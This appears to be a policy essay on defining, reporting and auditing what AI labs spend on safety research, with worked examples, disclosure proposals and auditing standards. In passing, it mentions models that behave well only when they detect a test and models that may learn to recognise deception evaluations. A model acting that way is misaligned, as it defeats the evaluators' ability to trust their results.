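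| Designing a new kind of misuse filter | Running the filter on customers' requests |
| Developing ways to keep control of AI agents | Ordinary computer security and guarding buildings |
| Paying outside researchers to do any of the above | Lobbying, public relations and legal advice |

An AI safety research expense would include researchers' pay, compute, contractors, data, grants, depreciation on equipment and a reasonable share of overhead. It should exclude the cost of training the model the researchers study. If a team spends $5 million studying a model that cost $1 billion to train, the safety expense is $5 million, because the company would have trained the model anyway.

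Compute also needs a common unit, since a new chip does more computing per hour than an old one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes converting all chip time into equivalent hours on one type of chip and publishing the conversion rates. Suppose safety researchers use 10 million hours on old chips, and everyone else uses 90 million hours on chips three times as fast. Safety research then gets 10 percent of the hours but only 3.6 percent of the computing.

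The figure should cover the whole company for a full year. If safety work uses 60 units of compute every week and other research normally uses 940, the safety share is usually 6 percent. In a week when a large training run doubles the compute used by other research to 1,880 units, the share falls to about 3 percent, although the safety researchers have done the same work.

### Defining safety by purpose, activity or team

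The draft definition classifies work by its purpose, so it can include safety work done anywhere in the company. But outsiders can't observe why work was done. Two engineers might run the same test, one to find out whether a model is dangerous and the other to advertise what it can do. Managers who wanted to report higher safety spending would learn to state a safety aim in their project plans.

A definition that lists activities is easier to check, because an auditor can ask whether a team ran a certain kind of test. But the list goes out of date as methods change, and one activity can serve several purposes.

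Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take on the opposite task of defining work that makes AI systems more capable, so that the compute companies use for it can be limited. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and that still works when companies adjust or redescribe their projects to avoid it. They prefer to count a doubtful activity as capabilities work, because wrongly exempting it would do more damage than wrongly including it. A safety figure should also leave out doubtful activities, since a company would be more tempted to overstate the figure than to understate it.

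But subtracting capabilities work from the total doesn't leave a safety figure. Westover and Sheffield also exempt some narrow product development, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Treating them as negligible makes sense for a limit on compute but not for a measure of spending, because a group of twenty theorists who hardly use any compute could still cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

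The simplest method is to report what the safety department spends. Companies already keep staff records and budgets by department, and for this reason *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates a headcount of researchers by team as moderately to highly feasible. Departmental spending is also the easiest figure to change without changing any research. A company could report a big increase by moving a large product group into the safety department. A company that places its safety researchers in product teams, where they may well be more effective, would report nothing.

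The best way to define an AI safety research expense is probably to list the activities that qualify and apply a purpose test to borderline projects. Auditors can use department records to find the work, but they shouldn't use them to determine whether it qualifies.

### Five hard cases

**Training on human preferences.** A company asks people which of two answers is better and trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers developed the method partly to get AI systems to pursue goals that nobody can write as a formula, and companies use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. It also makes models much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. A company that cared nothing about safety would still pay for most preference training, so most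 of the cost should count as product development.

**Interpretability** research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. It might expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, which the answers alone wouldn't show. But the same knowledge can help a company correct a model's false statements, and a Fortune profile of Anthropic linked the concerns of business customers to the company's research on interpretability and alignment (making models follow their developers' intentions). Interpretability can also make models more capable. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, and later that year another group used a test based on them to design a new type of model. Researchers can rarely predict such benefits, so most interpretability work still counts as safety research under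 a definition based on the work's main aim.

**Tests for dangerous abilities** check, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A company needs the results to choose suitable safeguards, but it also needs them to launch its product, much as a drug company needs trials. A test of hacking ability also measures a skill that security customers will pay for. Being needed for a launch doesn't disqualify the tests, because accountants normally count drug trials before approval as research. A bigger problem is that engineers can reuse a test's tasks to train a more capable model, in which case the company should treat the cost of writing the tasks as shared.

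**Misuse filters.** A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller model that checks requests and answers for signs of harmful use. Designing a new filter fits the research definition, but running it fits quality control. Filters may prevent more harm this year than any research project, but they are also a cost of serving each customer, like a bank's fraud checks, and they let a company sell a model it might otherwise have to withhold. Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models, which sounds more like operations than research.

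**Security.** A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so protecting the weights improves public safety. But the weights are also among the company's most valuable secrets, and it would protect them for commercial reasons anyway. Most security spending is therefore an ordinary administrative cost. Developing a new way to protect weights while a model is running could count as research.

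### A lab that spends $10 billion

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year, $7 billion of it on research and development and the rest on serving customers, selling and administration. The table starts with the work that is easiest to justify counting as safety research, then adds the other costs one at a time.

| Cost added | $ million | Running total | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated alignment and interpretability work | 350 | 350 | 3.5% |
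| Tests for dangerous abilities | 100 | 450 | 4.5% |
| Misuse filters | 300 | 750 | 7.5% |
| Preference training | 1,000 | 1,750 | 17.5% |
| Security | 250 | 2,000 | 20.0% |

The lab could report a safety research share anywhere from 3.5 to 20 percent without misstating any cost. Preference training makes up half of the largest total, so including it adds as much as the other four items combined.

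Some of these costs may not be research expense. If the lab spends $40 million designing filters and $260 million running them for customers, the $260 million is a cost of revenue. The security spending is mostly administrative expense. Without those two amounts, the highest total for safety research is $1.49 billion. If the lab capitalized part of a training run, some of the cost of preference training would also drop out of this year's expense. A safety figure based on spending, whether expensed or capitalized, would still include that cost.

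The share also depends on the denominator. Dividing by research and development spending instead of all spending raises the share for the dedicated work from 3.5 to 5 percent, and the share for the $1.49 billion from 14.9 to 21.3 percent.

Suppose the lab settles on a definition that counts the dedicated work, the dangerous-ability tests and the safety part of its preference training. It then only has to decide how to divide the preference training, which costs $1 billion, all of it for compute. Fifteen percent of the training examples concern safety, but leaving them out would save only $50 million, because the lab would still have to run the rest of the training. The safety department employs 40 percent of the staff who manage the training.

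| Rule for the shared compute | Preference training counted, $ million | Safety total, $ million | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all mixed work as capabilities work | 0 | 450 | 4.5% |
| Count only the extra cost of the safety examples | 50 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Divide by number of examples | 150 | 600 | 6.0% |
| Divide by headcount | 400 | 850 | 8.5% |
| Count everything that has some safety purpose | 1,000 | 1,450 | 14.5% |

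The research is identical in every row, yet the highest figure is more than three times the lowest. Dean and Larsen use the rule in the top row, which classifies any compute that makes models more capable as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. Under this rule, a project that is nine-tenths safety research can count entirely as capabilities compute, but a company gains little by describing product work as safety work.

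Counting only the extra cost comes closest to measuring what the lab gave up for safety, but it requires estimating the cost of a training run that never took place. The lab could avoid choosing a rule by reporting $450 million of safety research and, on a separate line, $1 billion of work that serves both purposes. Readers could then apply whichever rule they preferred.

### What AI companies have promised and reported

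In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a share of its compute to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives the terms as 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The pledged amount was therefore fixed at the 2023 level. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

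OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get compute. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it never received the promised 20 percent.

That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. This could be a much easier promise to keep. The invented lab spends 3.5 percent of its budget on dedicated alignment and interpretability work, but it reaches 20 percent if it also counts dangerous-ability tests, filters, preference training and security. OpenAI didn't list what counted toward its pledge, so outsiders couldn't have checked either version even with full access to the company's records.

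OpenAI was still grouping different kinds of work together in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, followed an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The paper lists securing research environments, monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act, and alignment research under the heading of stronger safeguards. Of these, only alignment research clearly belongs in a safety research expense. Security and monitoring may be just as important, but much of their cost is operational.

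On September 17, 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

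The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it can't be compared directly with a share of all compute or of all spending. To convert it to dollars, a reader has to guess how much of the company's compute went to research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If research used half of that and the July week was typical, safety compute cost about $300 million for the quarter. If research used all of it, safety compute cost at most about $600 million.

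Anthropic cautioned that the percentage doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The point is fair, though also convenient for a company reporting 6 percent. Gan's economic model makes a similar allowance by assuming that half of what a lab learns about safety at its usual level of effort needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from studying models already in use.

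Anthropic's prospectus doesn't seem to give a safety amount. Gan uses the prospectus to estimate that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, but takes the safety share from the September post, which suggests that the prospectus has no better figure. Mowshowitz lists ten main points from the filing, and none mentions a safety amount. Gan also quotes the prospectus as calling the company's compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If chips move freely between these uses, the company has to record what each chip is used for before it can calculate a safety cost.

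Alphabet and Meta include whatever they spend on AI safety research in their overall research totals.

### Proposals to disclose the spending

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give outsiders some version of a safety figure. They differ in what they measure and who would see it:

| Proposal | What companies would report | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) | Compute spending each quarter, with safety work as its own category | Investors and other market participants |
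| Chan and colleagues | Researchers by team, how compute is distributed, and compute's share of research spending | Mainly the company itself, with confidential reports to governments on the two compute measures |
| Anthropic | Safety's share of research compute | The public |
| Dean and Larsen | Shares of all compute, perhaps every two weeks | The public |

Most of them concentrate on compute. In its September post, Anthropic explained that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is probably true of total compute, but it is less true of the part used for safety. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capabilities research, partly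 because real safety research can make models more capable.

Dean and Larsen describe the process in most detail. A company would log every computing job, with its owner, code and data, and then sort the jobs using both AI and human reviewers. In their example, the published breakdown looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
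| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% |
| Misuse filters | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Other research is 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or about 6 percent, in line with Anthropic's figure. Filters have their own row, so a company couldn't raise its research figure by checking more customer requests. But "other research" means research that adds little to what models can do, which could include work unrelated to safety. So the company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of these projects, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen.

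None of these proposals gives the total cost of safety research, because a share of compute leaves out pay. The measures that Chan and colleagues suggest could fill the gap if a company reported them together. Suppose compute is 80 percent of a lab's research spending and staff are the other 20 percent. If safety research uses 6 percent of the compute and 15 percent of the staff, and its researchers earn the average salary, it accounts for 7.8 percent of research spending:

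0.80 × 6% + 0.20 × 15% = 7.8%

In this case, a lab that reported only compute would understate its safety share. Chan and colleagues note that staff data can be sensitive, but this calculation requires only totals, not individual salaries.

Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The invented lab would need to spend $2.33 billion to meet that target. Even the widest total in the example, which includes security and filters, falls short, but "ethical use" might cover enough additional work to close the gap. A minimum share is therefore of little use without a definition of what counts towards it.

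### Whether the law already requires a figure

No law in California, New York or the European Union appears to require AI companies to publish what they spend on safety research. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, but a company can describe its practices in detail without giving their cost. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several recent state laws as requiring companies to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

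The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training, but not to divide it between safety and other purposes. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the act agree to give the people responsible for managing serious risks suitable staff, money and compute, but they don't have to publish the amounts.

Dean and Larsen suggest putting their compute breakdown in the California framework first, because a company that misreports there can face penalties. They want to move the breakdown into financial disclosures, or a direct legal requirement, as soon as possible, so that false figures carry more liability.

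The US segment rule could already require some public companies to disclose their safety research expense. Suppose the invented lab has a single segment, deducts research spending when it calculates its profit, and gives its chief executive a monthly report showing $29 million of dedicated safety research. The lab would then have to disclose that expense if it is significant.

A percentage in the report might also be enough, but "six percent of research compute" gives an amount only if the report also shows what research compute cost. A one-week estimate like Anthropic's wouldn't qualify unless the company started sending such figures to its decision maker regularly.

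Significance is the hardest condition to judge. An investor in the invented lab might not care about $350 million out of $10 billion. Anthropic's investors could have more reason to care, because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The purpose stated on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Safety spending is one of the few figures that could show how much the company spends on that purpose. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but a company could reply that investors mostly want to know about revenue and compute, and FASB's rule doesn't settle the question.

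The segment rule also doesn't require a company to collect a figure that its managers don't use. Anthropic could also report such a figure in the statement that Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders at least every two years. The statement must explain how the company has promoted its public purpose and include facts measured against standards that its board has chosen. The board could make safety spending one of those standards, but the law doesn't require it to.

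## Whether a reported AI safety figure could be trusted

Suppose the invented lab adopts a written definition of AI safety research and reports $450 million for the year, out of $10 billion in total spending. Whether readers can trust the figure depends on what the lab would gain by changing it and whether anyone outside the lab could tell.

### Reasons to report too much or too little

A high safety figure impresses the public, helps a lab recruit researchers who won't join one that neglects safety, and supports its argument that it doesn't need more regulation. The lab could raise the figure by moving a product team into the safety department, charging its most expensive compute to safety, or running its biggest safety experiments in the week it measures. A legal limit on capabilities compute would give the lab a much stronger reason to inflate the figure, because it could then train a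 larger model by calling part of the training run safety research.

Investors, by contrast, give a lab a reason to report less safety spending if they see it as a cost that competitors avoid. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down such costs. A lab might count safety researchers under product teams, define safety spending narrowly or publish no figure.

Companies can also have reason to disclose less when the details could help competitors. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers had to take those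 parts on trust.

A lab may want to show recruits a high figure for safety spending and shareholders a low one. If its careers page and prospectus imply different amounts, a reviewer can ask why.

### An audited note or a separate report

If the lab put the figure in a note to its audited accounts, the auditor would have to test it, but normally only for errors large enough to be material to the accounts as a whole. If the lab's pre-tax profit is $1.5 billion, a rule of thumb of 5 percent of that profit sets the threshold at $75 million. Relabeling $60 million of product work as safety research would fall below the threshold and leave profit unchanged, but it would raise the reported safety figure from a true $390 million to $450 million. An auditor can set a lower threshold for one disclosure if smaller errors would influence investors, but might not think the safety figure qualifies. If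 the figure appears elsewhere in the annual report, the auditor mostly just reads it for conflicts with the accounts.

In a separate engagement, the accountant bases the threshold on the safety figure itself. Five percent of $450 million is $22.5 million, so the $60 million would exceed it.

The form of the figure affects which standard applies. A dollar total taken mainly from the ledger is historical financial information, and the international auditing standard ISA 805 covers audits of a single item like that. A share of compute or staff would come under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, notes that accountants can use this standard for a broad range of subjects. American accountants have similar standards.

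ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the accountant would test the lab's controls, trace a sample of projects to timesheets and compute logs, recalculate the shared costs, and then state that the figure follows the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant would mostly question staff and compare totals. AuditXYZ's *ISAE 3000*, a practitioners' guide, gives the usual wording of a limited assurance conclusion as "nothing has come to our attention". An accountant doing a limited review would probably notice a safety budget that doubled without any new staff, but could easily miss thirty product engineers who had started charging their time to a safety project.

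### Why an accountant can't certify that research worked

At either level, the accountant needs suitable criteria, meaning rules definite enough for competent people to reach similar answers. A written definition of safety research costs can meet that standard, but "research that made AI safer" is too vague to do so.

Suppose the lab spends $20 million studying deception and finds a training method that cuts deceptive answers in its tests from 4 percent to 1 percent. The accountant can confirm the $20 million and, with help, the test results. But the accountant can't tell from timesheets and invoices whether the model learned to recognize the tests, or whether the lab was about to fix the problem anyway. A project that finds nothing may also have been well worth its cost.

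Accountants can hire experts to help classify projects. The IAASB (2026) has amended ISAE 3000 to fit new ethics rules on using outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. Under those rules, the accountant must consider whether the expert is competent and objective. An AI researcher could judge whether a project is really interpretability work, but it may be hard to find one who knows the subject well and neither owns shares in a lab nor hopes to work for one.

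### Checking particular projects

The lab could instead hire an accountant to carry out a fixed list of checks, known as agreed-upon procedures. The international standard for these is ISRS 4400 (Revised). The accountant reports what each check found and gives no overall opinion. For example, the accountant might report that 37 of 40 sampled projects had a safety plan dated before the work began. Such a report is cheaper than an opinion and easy to understand, but it can't reveal problems that the checks don't cover.

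Samples are quite good at finding large-scale relabeling. If mislabeled work makes up a tenth of the compute on the list, the chance that Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects includes some of it is roughly:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If mislabeled work is only 2 percent of the compute, the chance falls to 45 percent. The reviewer must also recognize mislabeled projects, and one who recognizes half of them has a 79 percent chance of catching at least one in the first case. To find safety work that the lab left off the safety list, the reviewer has to sample the lab's other projects as well.

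Compute logs make these checks much stronger. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the logs would link each research job to the jobs it started and to any AI agent that launched it. A reviewer could then discover that a "safety" job had produced training data for the next product. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, says that inspectors can measure compute by examining measures such as operations per second and memory, which would help them confirm the total.

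Logs also miss compute that a lab uses through another company. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. They based that estimate on analysis rather than a trial. If it means 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed the 4 percent that their example company uses for research outside capabilities.

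### Signatures, regulators and lawsuits

The chief executive and finance chief of a US-listed company must certify its annual and quarterly reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. They would face that risk over a safety figure in those reports, but not over one in a blog post. Executives who have to sign usually make their staff check the figures first, which is useful because the signature itself doesn't verify them. Dean and Larsen expect a similar effect if labs disclose compute where false figures carry liability. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, or that employees could deceive them.

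A regulator with access to the records could check details that labs won't publish and apply the same rules to every company. Anthropic plans to allow similar access voluntarily. Evaluators from several outside organizations would work inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, and monitor metrics including how it divides its compute. But METR's experience suggests that the public may see little of what they find. Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for omissions. Defense auditors, for example, have little reason to look for them.

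Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in its prospectus without proving that it meant to mislead them. They would have to show that the safety figure mattered to investors, which is hard if the error is $60 million at a company spending $10 billion. California's SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A safety figure might count as a statement about how a lab manages that risk, though this is untested. Anthropic's compute cost about $1 million every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty alone wouldn't deter a company of that size. A lab can avoid both investor lawsuits and state penalties over a safety figure by not publishing one.

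### The statement that Delaware requires

Public benefit corporations already have to report on their purpose, under section 366 of the Delaware Code. Unit of Impact's *Delaware*, a guide for such companies, lists what the statement must contain. The invented lab could fit its safety figure into all four parts:

| Required content | What the lab might write |
|---|---|
| The board's objectives | Study and reduce the risk of serious harm from AI |
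| The standards for measuring progress | Safety research of at least 5 percent of research spending, under a published definition |
| Facts based on those standards | $450 million of $7 billion, or 6.4 percent |
| An assessment of success | The lab met its standard, and an accountant gave reasonable assurance on the figure |

This arrangement is weak because the board both sets the standard and grades the company against it. The board could choose an easier standard, such as the number of safety papers. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic's governance structure gives the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society.

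Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes that the statement goes only to stockholders, whereas other states typically require a public report. This matters less once anyone can buy a share and so receive the statement. FindLaw's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* shows that a company's charter or bylaws can require more frequent statements, publication, and an outside standard or certification. A lab that wanted readers to trust its figure could adopt all of these requirements without waiting for a new law.

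Shareholders have limited means of enforcing the duty to balance profit against public purpose. To sue a listed company over that duty, plaintiffs need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, according to Counsel Stack's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent would be $20 billion, so the $2 million alternative makes a lawsuit far more practical. But the suit concerns the balance the directors struck, over which they have wide discretion, so shareholders can't use it to have a court check the safety figure.

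Anthropic and OpenAI are both benefit corporations, and they are much larger than the few that are publicly traded. Some of the publicly traded ones publish impact reports on things that are easy to count. Warby Parker reports how many pairs of glasses it has helped distribute, and the insurer Lemonade reports its donations to charities. No AI developer appears to have published a benefit statement that gives an amount for safety research. Even a duty to publish may not achieve much without enforcement. In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray examined 100 early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had complied with their states' reporting rules.

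### Four objections

Critics could reasonably object that publishing a spending figure would reward labs for spending more, even if their research didn't improve. A lab could double its compute cost by running the same experiment twice. Publishing results beside the cost would help, and regulators could avoid making the figure a target. Cohen and colleagues' finding about research track records supports publishing both, but it relied on sales growth, and safety research has nothing as easy to count. The finding therefore doesn't show how much adding results would improve a safety figure. Even without results, the figure can show whether a lab kept a promise about spending, such as OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

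Relabeling is the objection with the most evidence. Chen and colleagues estimate that it made up about a quarter of reported research under China's tax threshold. To address this problem, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A lab that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. The group suggests starting at around 5 percent of compute, which would do little harm even if labs effectively spent it all on capabilities, and later raising the minimum to perhaps 25 percent.

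This should discourage labs from hiding valuable product work in the safety figure, but it wouldn't stop them from padding the figure with cheap, useless experiments that they don't mind publishing. The AI Futures Project also worries that labs would keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which could make the research less relevant. Nobody has tried the scheme, so its effect on relabeling is unknown. The evidence for project audits is also weak, because the low rate of disallowed costs in GAO's defense review has several possible explanations.

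Safety figures from different labs are hard to compare even when every number is accurate. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the extra compute that monitoring requires, while Anthropic's 6 percent is safety's share of research compute. If monitoring adds 20 units to every 100, it uses 17 percent of the total, and much of that wouldn't count as research compute anyway.

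A common definition, denominator and reporting period would fix that, and a separate line for mixed work would also help. In the lab example, setting a single rule for shared compute would remove the entire spread between 4.5 and 14.5 percent. Labs would still have to make judgments about individual projects, as the monitor maker did in its accounts. Both examples are invented, so they show how the problem arises but not how big it is at real labs.

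Common rules can also discourage safety research. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for measuring what a model cost to develop, partly to stop companies from gaming legal thresholds and partly to avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. If safety research counted toward a threshold, a lab just above it could escape regulation by doing less of that research.

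All this would cost small labs a larger share of their budgets. A $200,000 assurance fee would be 1.3 percent of the budget of a small lab that spends $15 million a year, while a $2 million fee would be 0.02 percent of the large lab's. A 2010 study by the finance professor Peter Iliev found that stricter auditing of internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced the market value of small American companies on net. Checking one figure should cost much less than auditing internal controls, but the study makes the concern about small labs credible.

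The obvious solution is to exempt smaller companies. The United Nations brief notes that only a few companies have the computing power for frontier AI, so exempting the rest would leave out little of the compute. It might leave out a larger share of safety research, because some small labs work almost entirely on safety. Those labs could instead report a single unaudited total, or pay for a few agreed-upon procedures every other year.

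### When safety spending doubles

Now suppose the invented lab reports $900 million of safety research, up from $450 million the year before. A reviewer would start by asking for the definition and the allocation rules from both years, and for this year's figure recalculated under last year's rules. Then the reviewer would compare the lab's records:

| Record | Suggests new work | Suggests new labels |
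|---|---|---|
| Staff lists and timesheets | New hires, or transferred staff with different tasks | The same people doing the same tasks in a renamed team |
| Other departments' budgets | Little change, or a fall explained by work that stopped | A matching fall, although the department's work continued |
| Project plans and their edit history | A safety aim that predates the work | A safety aim added after the work began |
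| Compute logs | New experiments, with results going to safety teams | Old jobs with new tags, or results going into product training |
| Ledger entries | Costs that build up through the year | Large transfers in the last weeks |
| Contracts and grants | Payments that the recipients confirm | Existing contracts with new descriptions |
| Research results | New findings, perhaps after a delay | Results that the lab had already credited to a product team |

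None of these signs is conclusive, but a reviewer inside the lab can tell relabeling from a real transfer of staff better than outside researchers can. The reviewer can read the engineers' code from before and after the move and interview them without their managers present. The lab would need to protect anyone who contradicted the official account.

The reviewer might explain the $450 million increase like this:

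| Source of the increase | $ million |
|---|---|
| Outside hires and their compute | 120 |
| Product engineers who moved to safety projects | 50 |
| Higher prices for the same amount of compute | 40 |
| Product teams that joined the safety department but kept their old work | 90 |
| Running misuse filters, which the lab didn't count last year | 100 |
| A new rule that charges some preference training to safety | 50 |
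| Total | 450 |

Under last year's rules, spending rose by $210 million, or 47 percent, to $660 million. Excluding higher compute prices, the increase was 38 percent. The lab could defend counting the filters and preference training if it disclosed the change and restated last year's figure. Counting the $90 million for teams that kept doing the same work would be much harder to defend.

The reviewer would also compare the increase with the lab's growth. If all research spending doubled to $14 billion, safety's share fell from 6.4 to 4.7 percent under last year's rules, while the published figures show no change. Real labs can grow even faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. With fourfold annual growth, a lab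 that really doubled its spending on safety compute in a year would still halve safety's share of compute.
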